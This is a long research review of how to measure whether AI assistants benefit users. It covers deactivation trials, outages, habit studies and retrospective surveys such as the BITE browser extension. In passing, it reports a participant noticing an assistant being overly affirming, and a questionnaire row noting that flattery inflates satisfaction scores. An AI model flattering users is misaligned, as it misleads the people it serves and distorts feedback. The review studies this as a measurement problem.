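Maps and chatbots that suggest recipes work just as well for someone whose friends don't use them. A trap is more likely where people compete. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) looked for such a trap among parents of teenagers. They used enforced offers to measure how much parents would pay for a $60, three-month premium AI subscription for their child. Each parent answered for four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI.

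In the main experiment, with 993 American parents, the amount parents would pay rose by about $1.83 for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of teenagers using AI. It was more than 60% higher when 80% of teenagers used AI than when 20% did. Yet 44% of parents said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI. The figure was 57% among parents who also read about the exam results in the Turkish trial. Reading about the trial made parents more pessimistic about AI's effect on thinking skills but barely changed what they would pay.

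Telling parents that more teenagers used AI didn't significantly improve their opinion of its quality or reduce their support for a ban. This is evidence against the explanation that parents think a tool must be good if everyone uses it. About a fifth of parents who favored a ban mentioned the risk of falling behind when asked why they let their own child use AI.

This is good evidence that social pressure can raise what people will pay for AI, but weaker evidence of a full trap. The question about a ban was a hypothetical yes or no, whereas the students had to put a price on everyone quitting. Parents also saw all four situations together, which may have suggested that their answers should differ. The method is also hard to follow. About half of those who started failed a question about how it worked, and the researchers excluded them.

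The pressure could extend to jobs. Almost half of the users whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed used AI for work, and some may have demanded money to give it up because their colleagues would still have it. The researchers acknowledge leaving out effects on other people. But if AI helps a programmer fix a bug, the customers benefit too, so a price that reflects competition with colleagues could still understate the total benefit. Researchers could test for a trap by asking people what they would accept, or pay, for everyone in their occupation to go without AI for a month.

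### Habit and self-control

People may also put a high price on something they use more than they would like. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) studied this in a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, whose phones recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. This suggests that use is partly habit, since using the apps less now made people want them less later.

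The researchers also let a random group set daily time limits on their own apps, which most couldn't immediately override. Nobody paid them to, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to do.

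Allcott and colleagues then used these results in a model in which overuse today strengthens tomorrow's habit. They estimate that without self-control problems, people would use the apps 48 minutes less per day, or 31% less. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions. It also relies on data from volunteers whom the researchers helped to set their limits, so other people might respond less.

People can use something too much and still be better off having it. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American social media users. Estimates of consumer surplus for individual platforms run from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. The loss is comparatively small because people would cut the minutes they value least. But the surplus estimates take other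 people's use as given, so they could include the loss from being left out. People can also demand a high price to give up something that slightly harms them. In one experiment, users demanded a median of about $100 to leave Facebook for four weeks, and those who left reported slightly higher well-being.

AI assistants could be habit-forming in the same way, but the month-long trials of companionable conversation offer only weak evidence of it. Regular users' high WTA doesn't show whether they have formed a habit, because people who benefit more from AI also have good reason to use it more. Starting the survey's month without AI the next morning may reduce the influence of momentary temptation, but it doesn't reduce the influence of existing habits.

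Willingness to pay for optional time limits would be a better test for chatbots. Someone who keeps talking to an AI companion until two in the morning might be glad to pay for a limit, while someone who relies on an assistant to fix their code has no reason to.

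## Experiments that take AI assistants away

A user who asks for $50 to go without AI for a month is predicting what that month would be like. Researchers can test such predictions with a deactivation experiment, in which they randomly assign some existing users of a technology to give it up for a time and compare them with users who keep it. Economists have mostly used the method on social media. In 2026 a team based mainly at Stanford University used it on AI assistants and found that people who gave up the assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely.

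### What the experiment compares

Deactivation experiments sample people who already use the technology, often every day, and who will stop for a price the researchers can afford. Some of them cheat, so there are two ways to state the result. Researchers can compare everyone in the two groups, whether or not they obeyed, or they can estimate the effect of actually stopping:

effect of stopping = (difference in outcome between the groups) / (difference in the share of use given up)

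Suppose the group assigned to stop cuts its usual use by 80%, the control group doesn't cut back, and loneliness differs by 0.08 SD between the groups. The effect of stopping completely is then 0.10 SD (0.08 ÷ 0.8), but only for people whom the payment persuades to stop.

*Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* points out that a control group that carries on as usual may not account for demand effects, because only the people who quit have a reason to expect a change. The larger trials therefore have the control group quit too, but only for a day or a week, so that everyone signs up to quit and gets paid for it.

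It is tempting to read the result backward and conclude that if stopping makes people less lonely, starting must have made them lonelier. The two comparisons are different:

effect of stopping = outcome after long use and a break − outcome after long use without a break

effect of starting = outcome after some use − outcome after no use at all

Taking an AI assistant away has the reverse effect of providing one only if past use has no lasting effect. Research cited by Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, found that customer-support agents who had worked with an AI assistant for several months kept up their faster pace when it went down. Taking the assistant away from them would make it look useless, although they had apparently learned to work faster by using it. Such an experiment can also overstate the benefit. A programmer who has forgotten how to find bugs without AI will struggle when it is taken away,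 and that struggle will be counted as a benefit of having AI.

Deactivation experiments are still useful in practice because they test whether people who use AI now would be better off taking a break. Other questions will also get harder to study as people who have never used AI become scarce.

### What happened when people left Facebook

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known deactivation experiment, with 2,897 Facebook users. Those who left the platform for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections spent less time online and more time watching TV alone and seeing family and friends. They also knew less about the news, held less polarized political views and reported higher well-being.

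After the experiment, people who had left Facebook used it less and put a lower price on it. The researchers concluded that the usual estimates of consumer surplus may be too high. That follows if people had overestimated how much they would miss Facebook, because the later price is then better informed, much like a judgment on reflection. But the weeks away may instead have weakened a habit, and the fall in price doesn't show which happened. If a habit weakened, both prices could have been accurate when people gave them, just as someone who has given up coffee can truthfully say that they need it less than they used to.

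*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2026) reports a much larger experiment, conducted before the 2020 presidential election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. About a quarter of them could earn $150 by staying off the platform for six weeks. The rest could earn $25 by staying off for only the first week. Meta deactivated the accounts and could see who logged back in.

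At the end, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious over the past four weeks. Leaving Facebook improved a combined score by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result no longer met the researchers' threshold for significance after they adjusted for the many other outcomes they tested. Both effects are small. An improvement of 0.060 SD would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The average psychological intervention in one large review had an effect of 0.27 SD.

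Tracking software on some participants' phones showed that about three-quarters of the time people saved by leaving Facebook, and all of the time they saved by leaving Instagram, went to other apps. The experiment therefore mostly compared using Facebook or Instagram with using other apps. The 2020 study found a bigger shift to offline activities, but it relied on participants' own reports of what they did.

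Reviews of smaller trials disagree about whether breaks from social media help. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten trials with 1,491 people and estimated an improvement of 0.25 SD. *Am I Happier Without You?* (Liu, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) also found a small benefit. But Newser's *Brief Social Media 'Detox' Can Improve Mental Health* mentions broader reviews of digital detoxes that found little or no effect. The length of the break may explain some of the disagreement, since *Causal effects of social media use on self-esteem* cites a review in which breaks had to last at least two weeks to help.

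The estimate from the ten trials is four times as large as the Facebook result, which came from a single experiment with more than ten times as many people. Depression and general mood are different outcomes, so both figures could be right. But small trials in which the control group carries on as usual are the most likely to pick up participants' expectations. The large experiment is the better guide for a study of AI, and it suggests an effect too small to detect reliably with a few hundred people.

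### Two weeks without ChatGPT

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Few treated it as a companion. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The trial usefully complements the month-long trials of companionable conversation because its participants, like most people, used AI mainly to get things done.

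The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to go without AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to go without them for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses belonging to ChatGPT and its competitors. It also checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations to detect use on their phone. Participants filled in five surveys, from just before the break to the end of the two weeks, and a sixth two weeks later. On most other days they reported how they felt, how many people they had interacted with, and how long they had spent socializing and working.

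| Outcome | Two weeks off compared with one day off (SD) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.10 lower | Yes |
| In-person interactions | 0.18 higher | Yes |
| Social support | 0.10 higher | Yes |
| Daily social interactions | 0.15 higher | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.14 higher | No |
| Daily time spent socializing | 0.13 higher | No |
| Daily time spent working | 0.05 lower | No |
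| Loneliness two weeks after the break | 0.16 lower | Yes |

The gaps in daily interactions and in time spent socializing both widened as the break went on. People's emotional state and broader measures of well-being did not change significantly, either during the break or at the follow-up.

A difference of 0.10 SD means the average person who gave up AI for two weeks was less lonely than about 54% of the control group. The larger follow-up figure doesn't show that the benefit grew, because only 442 people answered that survey and the researchers analyzed it with a different method.

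People who had been using ChatGPT for longer benefited more from the break. How many minutes they spent on it each day made no difference, which is surprising if AI was replacing time with other people. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI gradually becomes part of people's routines, so removing it changes more for long-term users. That could be right, but people who signed up early may also differ from later users in other ways.

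### Could something else explain the drop in loneliness?

Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, or about $170 a month. According to the demand curve fitted to the March 2026 survey of what people would accept, about a quarter of American users would refuse that amount, and they account for nearly nine-tenths of the total value. Even if the curve overstates the highest valuations, the trial clearly left out many of the people who believe they benefit most. It can't show whether those people would also be less lonely without AI, or what they would lose.

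Dropout is a more direct threat to the result. By the end of the two weeks, 25.7% of the control group had dropped out, compared with 14.1% of the treatment group. This may be because treatment participants could earn an $80 bonus and control participants only $5.71. In the Facebook and Instagram experiments, the groups' dropout rates differed by only about two percentage points.

As a rough calculation, suppose that everyone who would finish the study in the control group would also finish it in the treatment group. Then about 14% of the people who finished in the treatment group would have dropped out if they had been in the control group. They could produce the whole effect only if they ended up about 0.7 SD less lonely than the other finishers, after adjusting for how lonely they were at the start, which is unlikely. But a gap of only 0.1 SD would be enough to push the result past the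 usual threshold for significance. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they gave more weight to finishers who resembled the dropouts, but this helps only if the finishers and dropouts were alike in ways the surveys measured.

Participants also knew which group they were in. Someone who is paid to give up AI and asked every day how many people they have talked to can guess what the researchers are looking for. After the break, the treatment group reported using AI much less than the control group, by 0.43 SD, but the ChatGPT records of 326 participants show no significant difference. People may have cut back on other assistants, and those who shared their records may not be typical. Some participants may also have reported what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. But people trying to please the researchers would probably have reported being happier too, and the treatment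 group did not.

The researchers changed their analysis after registering it. They had planned to compare the groups at the end of the break, adjusting for where people started, but instead used a model that combined all the surveys and adjusted for demographic differences. They report that an analysis close to the original plan gives estimates of similar size in the same direction, so the change probably didn't create the effect. However, it does make the published significance level less convincing.

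The researchers had also planned for enough people to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times what they found. Combining several surveys made the trial more precise, with a margin of error of about 0.09 SD. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, a trial this precise would produce a significant result only about one time in five, and any significant estimate would be at least almost double the true effect. The real effect on loneliness may therefore be smaller than 0.10 SD. OpenAI helped to fund the participants' payments but had no role in the research, and the result does not favor its product.

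Overall, the evidence favors a small reduction in loneliness among people who don't mind giving up AI, but it isn't conclusive without a replication.

### Lost contact or saved time

Zhao and colleagues attribute their result to AI replacing small exchanges with other people. Participants described asking relatives for recipes and brainstorming with coworkers. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of calling her mother might give the answer five stars, a rating that could be accurate about the recipe but wouldn't reflect the missed conversation.

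Only a minority of participants described anything like this. When the researchers asked the treatment group how their social lives had changed, 41.5% of the answers mentioned an improvement and 42.3% mentioned little or no change. About 19% described seeking out more interaction, 7.7% described turning to people for something they would otherwise have asked AI, and 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions. Socializing more and enjoying it more after a week statistically accounted for part of the later drop in loneliness. But the researchers didn't randomly assign how much people socialized, and feeling less lonely can also make people more sociable.

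AI could instead help people's social lives by saving time. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, studied what people do with that time, using browsing records from home computers in more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. People who take up ChatGPT may differ from those who don't, so the researchers measured how much each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, overlapped with what a chatbot can do. They used this overlap to predict who would adopt ChatGPT, and compared changes in browsing between households with more and less overlap rather than between adopters and non-adopters.

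Blank and colleagues estimate that adopting ChatGPT increased the time households spent on leisure sites to about 4.5 times its previous level, but did not change the time they spent on productive tasks such as education and job hunting. Because households mostly used ChatGPT around productive tasks, Blank and colleagues infer that households got more done in the same time. Their model implies that ChatGPT made these tasks 76% to 176% more efficient.

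The size of the leisure effect calls for caution. Households with 1 SD more overlap were only 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. The two estimates imply that these households' leisure browsing rose by about 4% more than other households', and the method attributes all of that difference to the few extra adopters. If something else made the same households browse for fun slightly more after 2021, such as moving their errands to a phone, the method would multiply that increase by about 40.

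Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't contradict the deactivation trial. The data cover websites on home computers but not phones or life offline, so they can't show whether the extra leisure involved other people. AI could give someone an extra hour to watch videos while also replacing a phone call to a friend, leaving them with more free time but less company.

At work, people often spend the time they save on more work. Fortune (2025) reports that workers in an earlier study by the economist Anders Humlum put more than 80% of the time they saved with AI into other work tasks and less than 10% into breaks or leisure. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that AI chatbots had no detectable effect on Danish workers' recorded hours, and ruled out a change of more than 2% two years after ChatGPT appeared. These findings make it less surprising that Zhao's participants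 worked about as long without AI as with it. Many people's hours depend on their employer, so the participants could have lost something without AI even though their hours stayed about the same.

### Diaries, bans and outages

*AI Deactivation* measured working time but not what people produced. A small South Korean study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of what may have changed. Ten heavy users, including students, a programmer and an English teacher, went four working days without AI and kept a diary. They put tasks off until they could use AI again, and settled for lower standards. One stopped polishing emails to a professor. Several underestimated how long a task would take without AI, and some worked overtime to finish.

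These participants also turned to other people for help, which supports Zhao's explanation. They had avoided asking before because they didn't want to be a burden, yet some found the help better than AI's. They felt prouder of work they had done alone and understood it better. All ten said that AI had got in the way of developing their skills. The study had no comparison group and the break was short, so it can't show how common these experiences are, but it identifies costs and benefits that a loneliness questionnaire would miss. Relying on volunteers can also make going without AI look easier than it is. One student said she wouldn't have joined if she'd had a coding assignment that week.

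Larger studies of abstinence are planned. The University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases* seeks volunteers for a trial that first blocks AI in a way participants can bypass, then blocks it fully. The trial measures participants' thinking, stress and productivity.

Bans and outages remove AI from people who did not choose to give it up, including those who value it most. When Italy banned ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, researchers compared programmers there with programmers in other countries. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italians released less software for two business days and then recovered. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found no systematic effect overall. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that the ban cut novices' productivity by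 15.2% but had no significant effect on more experienced programmers.

The novices still hadn't fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. If they had only been missing a useful tool, they should have recovered once they could use it again, so either the ban disrupted their work in some lasting way or something else was holding Italian novices back. ChatGPT was also only a few months old, and programmers could get around the ban. These studies therefore provide little evidence of how people would cope without the AI agents of 2026.

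Wu studied more recent outages. He collected records of 5,868 failures at 30 AI providers and compared them with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain where people run automated trading programs. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell by about a third. It was still down by about as much two days later, then rebounded the day after that. Programs already running kept trading as usual. The rebound suggests that outages delayed much of the work rather than preventing it.

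Investors also seem to trade less when they can't use AI. Singapore Management University describes a study in which stock trading volume fell by roughly 10% during ChatGPT outages, and *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found that trading by individual investors fell by 5.6%. This is good evidence that people rely on AI, but not that it benefits them, because some investors might be better off trading less.

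### Slow benefits and collective effects

People may miss an assistant within two weeks, but that is too little time to lose most of what it might provide over time. Someone using AI to learn Spanish or start a business wouldn't see much difference. Slow harms are equally hard to detect. In Zhao's trial, people who had given up AI felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the control group two weeks after the break, but not at the end of it. The break could have had a lasting benefit, but the result could also be due to chance, since the researchers tested many outcomes.

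Each participant also gave up AI alone, while almost everyone they knew kept it. In the notation used for social media, where X is the share of other people using a product, the trial estimates

u(0, X) − u(1, X)

at today's value of X. If everyone stopped at once, the change would be

u(0, 0) − u(1, X)

and the two could differ a great deal. People who quit alone may fall behind, as some of the parents who favored a ban feared for their children, and one of the Korean participants said that people who don't use AI are now the only ones losing out. Stopping together could also have a larger effect on loneliness. If friends and colleagues also lost their assistants, they would have more reason to call each other with questions. Or the people who know the answers might get so many questions that they stopped picking up the phone.

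Researchers could test this by randomly assigning whole offices, classes or groups of friends to go without AI together. They could measure what the groups produce and how lonely their members feel, and ask each person before and after how much they would need to be paid to give up AI for a month. If that amount fell, as it did for Facebook, the first amount would be a doubtful measure of what AI was worth to them. If it rose because people had discovered how much harder their work was without AI, a little extra company might not make up for that.

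## Surveys that ask for a judgment after the event

Researchers can wait until someone has acted on an assistant's advice, then ask what they think of it. This can show more than a star rating, and it asks less of people than giving up AI for two weeks. The woman who reread her message on Thursday had formed such a judgment without anyone asking. Researchers who want thousands of these judgments have to decide when to ask and how to word the question, and both decisions can change the answers.

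### Recording the day as people live it

One way psychologists measure how people feel in daily life is experience sampling, in which people carry a device that prompts them at random moments to report what they are doing and how they feel. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and his colleagues began doing this with pagers in the 1970s, and researchers now use phones. People report on the present moment, so they have little to misremember.

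Random prompts are an inefficient way to study something as brief as an AI chat. Someone who is awake for 16 hours and spends 20 minutes with an assistant is using it for about 2% of that time. With six prompts a day, a researcher would catch a chat about once every eight days. Sending a prompt after every chat would solve this, but the researcher would learn nothing about the rest of the day, such as whether the person's evenings had become lonelier.

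The day reconstruction method covers a whole day in one sitting. Daniel Kahneman and four colleagues introduced it in a 2004 study of 909 employed women in Texas. Each woman divided the previous day into episodes. For each episode, she noted what she was doing and with whom, and rated how strongly she had felt various emotions. Socializing after work was among the most pleasant activities and commuting among the least. Going through the day in order is meant to help people recall how each part felt instead of relying on a general impression.

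People use rating scales differently, so researchers sometimes measure only the share of time in which a person's strongest feeling was unpleasant. If such episodes take up 4 of 16 waking hours, the share is 25%. A researcher could compare this share on days with and without a long talk with an AI companion, although a bad day may also have prompted the talk.

Both methods measure experienced utility, so they suit companionship better than advice.

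### When to ask and what to show

The right delay depends on the task. A quarrel may take a few days to play out, and a change of career may take years. If researchers ask too early, nothing has happened yet. If they ask too late, people have forgotten the conversation and many have stopped answering surveys. (Some developers have tried to avoid the wait by simulating the consequences during training.)

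The simplest option is to ask after a fixed delay. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a trial in which some people had a session with a chatbot and others only filled in surveys. That day, 61.7% of the chatbot group and 19.3% of the comparison group reported a sudden insight. A week later, the figures among those who responded were 55.7% and 22.8%. Without the comparison group, readers might have credited the chatbot with all of the insights. Self-reports also can't establish whether the insights were true.

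*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Some of these platforms ask about a user's last session at the start of the next one. This is convenient, but it leaves out users who were so unhappy that they never returned.

Surveys sent after a fixed delay also lose people who don't respond. Suppose 60 of 100 users are glad they took an assistant's advice and 40 regret it. If half of the glad users answer the survey but only a quarter of those with regrets do, 30 of the 40 answers will be favorable, and the company will see 75% approval instead of 60%. Companies try to correct for this by giving more weight to answers from the kinds of users who seldom respond. That works if, say, young people both answer less and regret more, but not if people of every age stay silent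 because the advice went badly and they would rather not think about it.

Researchers must also decide whether to show people the conversation again. People who don't reread it may blame the assistant for something they thought of themselves, or forget a warning it gave, but rereading may lead them to judge the writing instead of what it did for them. Researchers could ask once before showing the transcript and once afterward to measure how much rereading changes the answer.

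The wording of the question also affects the answers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, several platforms have found large differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?". Asking whether something was worth the time sets a low bar, and people seldom choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale. One YouTube survey dealt with this by using mostly superlatives as answer options, up to "absolutely outstanding".

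The question of what would have happened without AI comes closest to the definition of benefit but is also the hardest to answer. METR's programmers got it wrong even though they had done similar tasks with and without AI. Questions about regret seem easier because people can report the feeling directly, but regret has its own biases.

### Eight people, asked twice

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, tested a way to ask for people's judgment after they have had a chance to act. Their browser extension, BITE, works with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and uses a language model to sort each conversation by topic. If the topic is one of nine, such as travel, homework or relationships, a pop-up asks the user to rate the conversation on five-point scales for usefulness, clarity, harmfulness, relevance, accuracy and trust.

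The second survey appears when the user opens a related email in Gmail. In the researchers' example, a student asks ChatGPT where to go on vacation, books a trip and receives a confirmation. To decide whether an email is related, BITE checks that it has the same topic as the conversation and then calculates

similarity = words found in both texts / different words found in either text

The survey appears if the result is above 0.5, which for two texts with 90 distinct words each means sharing more than 60. The user then sees the original conversation and a summary of related browsing, and says whether they would now rate the conversation differently. They can also choose whether to share their browsing history from the time in between.

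Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating.

| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change | Asymmetry index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | −0.33 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | −0.60 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | −0.74 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | −1.00 |
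| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | +1.00 |

The asymmetry index shows which way people changed their minds:

index = (number that rose − number that fell) / (number that rose + number that fell)

For trust, the index is (8 − 32) / 40 = −0.60. An index of −1 means every change was downward, and 0 means rises and falls were equally common. The index ignores ratings that stayed the same, so it can make changes of opinion look more common than they were. Of the 71 trust ratings, 45% fell, 11% rose and 44% didn't change.

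Participants' explanations suggest some of these changes were well founded. One had relied on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy and confidently emailed it to colleagues, one of whom then explained that the policy had been repealed. Another raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading several papers on the subject. A third followed an AI recipe, needed YouTube to make sense of it and ended up with less food than expected, although that conversation wasn't among the 71.

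The numbers are much weaker evidence than they look. The 40 changed trust ratings came from at most eight people, and someone who becomes suspicious of AI may lower a dozen ratings for the same reason, so the changes can't be treated as independent. If they were independent and equally likely to go either way, a split as lopsided as 32 to 8 would occur by chance about once in 5,500 tries. The researchers' test gives a probability of about 1 in 22 (p = .045). For the clarity ratings it gives p = .068, even though all 29 changes were downward, so the test must have used far fewer than 29 data points, perhaps one per person. Trust was also the only one of the five qualities to pass the usual threshold of .05. With five independent tests and no real changes, at least one would pass about 23% of the time.

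The email trigger can select only conversations that lead to an email in similar words, and 69% of the conversations BITE captured were about homework. It would miss a partner's cold reply, for example, if that came as a text message or as silence, as it probably would. An email also doesn't prove that the person acted on the advice, or that the advice caused what happened next.

Some of the fall may not be due to new information. A rating of 5 out of 5 can only stay the same or go down, so if first ratings are high, careless answering alone will produce more falls than rises. Asking people whether they would now rate something differently also invites them to do so. The study needed a comparison group that gave a second rating after 44 hours without any related event. The surveys also seem to have had an effect, since one participant said answering them repeatedly had made her notice how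 often the assistant was overly affirming.

BITE shows that collecting a second judgment is practical, and that people often change their minds within two days. It can't show how often first ratings of AI are too generous. The comparison also leaves out usefulness, the quality closest to benefit.

### What regret can and can't measure

People don't enjoy admitting regret, which makes it seem like good evidence of harm, but how much they regret a decision depends partly on whether they acted or failed to act. In a 1994 paper, the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec asked people to compare their biggest regret about an action with their biggest regret about an inaction. When people considered only the past week, 53% regretted the action more, but when they looked back over their whole lives, 84% regretted the inaction more.

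Suppose one AI assistant encourages users to speak up in a quarrel and another encourages them to wait. A survey a week later will identify users who regret what they said. It will mostly miss users who waited and let a friendship lapse, because their regret may take years to form. The cautious assistant could therefore score better on the survey while giving worse advice.

Kahneman suspected that regret over an action and regret over an inaction were different emotions. The first is often hot, like wanting to kick yourself, whereas the second can be a wistful thought about what might have been. He later published a paper with Gilovich and Medvec that partly resolved their disagreement by accepting this distinction. A survey that asks only how bad people feel may therefore understate regrets about things they didn't do.

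Results also affect how people judge a decision. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to rate a doctor's decision to go ahead with a heart operation. Participants rated it worse when told that the patient had died than when told that he had survived, although the doctor had known the same risks in both cases. Likewise, a user who asks for a raise on an AI's advice may call the advice bad if the boss refuses.

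Outcome bias is a serious problem for judging a single conversation but a smaller one for comparing assistants. Suppose one assistant's advice works out for 80% of users and another's for 60%, and everyone who gets a bad result regrets taking the advice, however sensible it was. Then 20% of the first assistant's users and 40% of the second's will feel regret, which ranks the assistants correctly. The comparison works only if researchers assign users to the assistants at random.

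Hindsight bias, the tendency to see what happened as having been predictable, is harder to average out. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate the chances of various outcomes. Afterward, when students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher chance than they had. A user who gets advice that fails may similarly feel that any decent assistant would have foreseen the failure. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether their participants' later ratings reflect better judgment, changed expectations or hindsight bias. Recording people's predictions in advance lets researchers check for hindsight bias.

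Studies of phone use show that people regret some uses much more than others. In *Reflect, not Regret* (2021), Hyunsung Cho and colleagues combined a week of experience sampling with usage logs and interviews from 29 Android users. Participants weighed what they had gained from an app against what else they could have done with the time, and their regret varied between features of the same app. They often opened Instagram to search for something and got sidetracked by suggested posts. In *What Makes Smartphone Use Meaningful or Meaningless?* (2018), Kai Lukoff and colleagues found that people got less meaning from their phones when they used them out of habit to pass the time.

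The question "Do you regret using ChatGPT?" would be too broad, because the same person may be glad of the help with a tax form and regret the two hours of idle questions that followed. Researchers would do better to ask about a particular conversation and what it replaced.

### What people say they want from a feed

Social media companies have had more time than AI companies to compare what people do with what they say they want. Twitter's algorithm chose posts largely by predicting whether a user would reply to them, share them or linger on them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether users wanted the posts it chose.

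In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. For each person, the researchers collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one when they used Twitter.

Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 SD, but rated its political posts 0.18 SD lower than those in the recent set. The algorithm's posts also expressed much more anger (by 0.47 SD) and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 SD). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to what users said they wanted, at least for political posts.

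Milli and colleagues then reranked each person's roughly 20 posts by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but it was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other side. It also removed hostility toward the reader's own side but not toward the reader's opponents. This suggests that the posts people say they want can be as one-sided as the posts they click on. The small pool may have contributed to the one-sidedness, since the algorithm had already picked about half of the posts. People might have welcomed polite posts from opponents if there had been more of them.

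The audit covers a single moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. A later study of the same site, since renamed X, also found a gap between engagement and what people say matters to them. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared 715 users' personal values with those expressed in posts. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the values the algorithm promoted correlated slightly negatively with theirs (−0.15). Likes and reposts matched people's values much better than replies did, probably because people often reply to argue. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. An AI company that counts follow-up messages as approval could make the same mistake, since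 users also write back to complain.

Neither study asked people to look back after living with the consequences. In Milli and colleagues' study, users gave their opinion of a post right after reading it. Such an opinion is more deliberate than a click but less informed than a judgment made a month later.

### Was it worth your time?

Several platforms now ask users some version of this question. According to Gupta (2021), in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, Facebook began asking users in 2019 whether posts were worth their time, mostly outside their immediate reaction to the post. YouTube measures "valued watchtime", the time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars. A member of its recommendations team explains why by describing late nights he spent watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. He also acknowledges that people may be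 very satisfied with a video arguing that the Earth is flat.

Surveys can correct a company's guesses about what people like. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly chosen viewers how well a video matched their interests. When the company's earlier rules had identified a video as a good match, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time.

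Many surveys that ask for a judgment after the event still measure momentary satisfaction, even when their questions sound reflective. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues report in *Retentive Relevance* that Meta collected 76,263 answers to "Was this video worth your time?", all of them immediately after the video. The viewers were judging perhaps 30 seconds and didn't yet know whether they would be tired the next day.

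Meta's researchers then tested whether the answers helped predict who would return the following day. A model that used only people's behavior and background was right 78% of the time. Adding the answers about worth didn't improve its accuracy, but adding answers about whether people were likely to return for similar posts raised it to 83%. This is good evidence that the second question is better at predicting visits, but it doesn't show that the first is worse at measuring value. If a company keeps only the survey questions that predict return visits, it will end up with another measure of engagement.

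Companies can also choose questions that produce the answers they want. Cunningham and colleagues mention experimenting with wording to find "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention", such as showing users less of some kinds of content. An AI company could similarly look for the wording that makes its assistant seem most beneficial. This would be harder if, before collecting any answers, the company published its questions and how long after the event it would ask them.

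### A questionnaire for an advice session

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an assistant gives good advice about quarrels. The questionnaire below takes a few minutes and starts before the conversation. The last four questions come ten days later, when most people will have acted and seen some response.

| When | Question | Reason for asking | Bias that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | What do you want to happen? | Gives a standard that the assistant hasn't influenced | People may change their goals for good reasons |
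| Right after the chat | How satisfied are you with this conversation? (1 to 7) | Records momentary satisfaction for comparison | Flattery and fluent writing raise the score |
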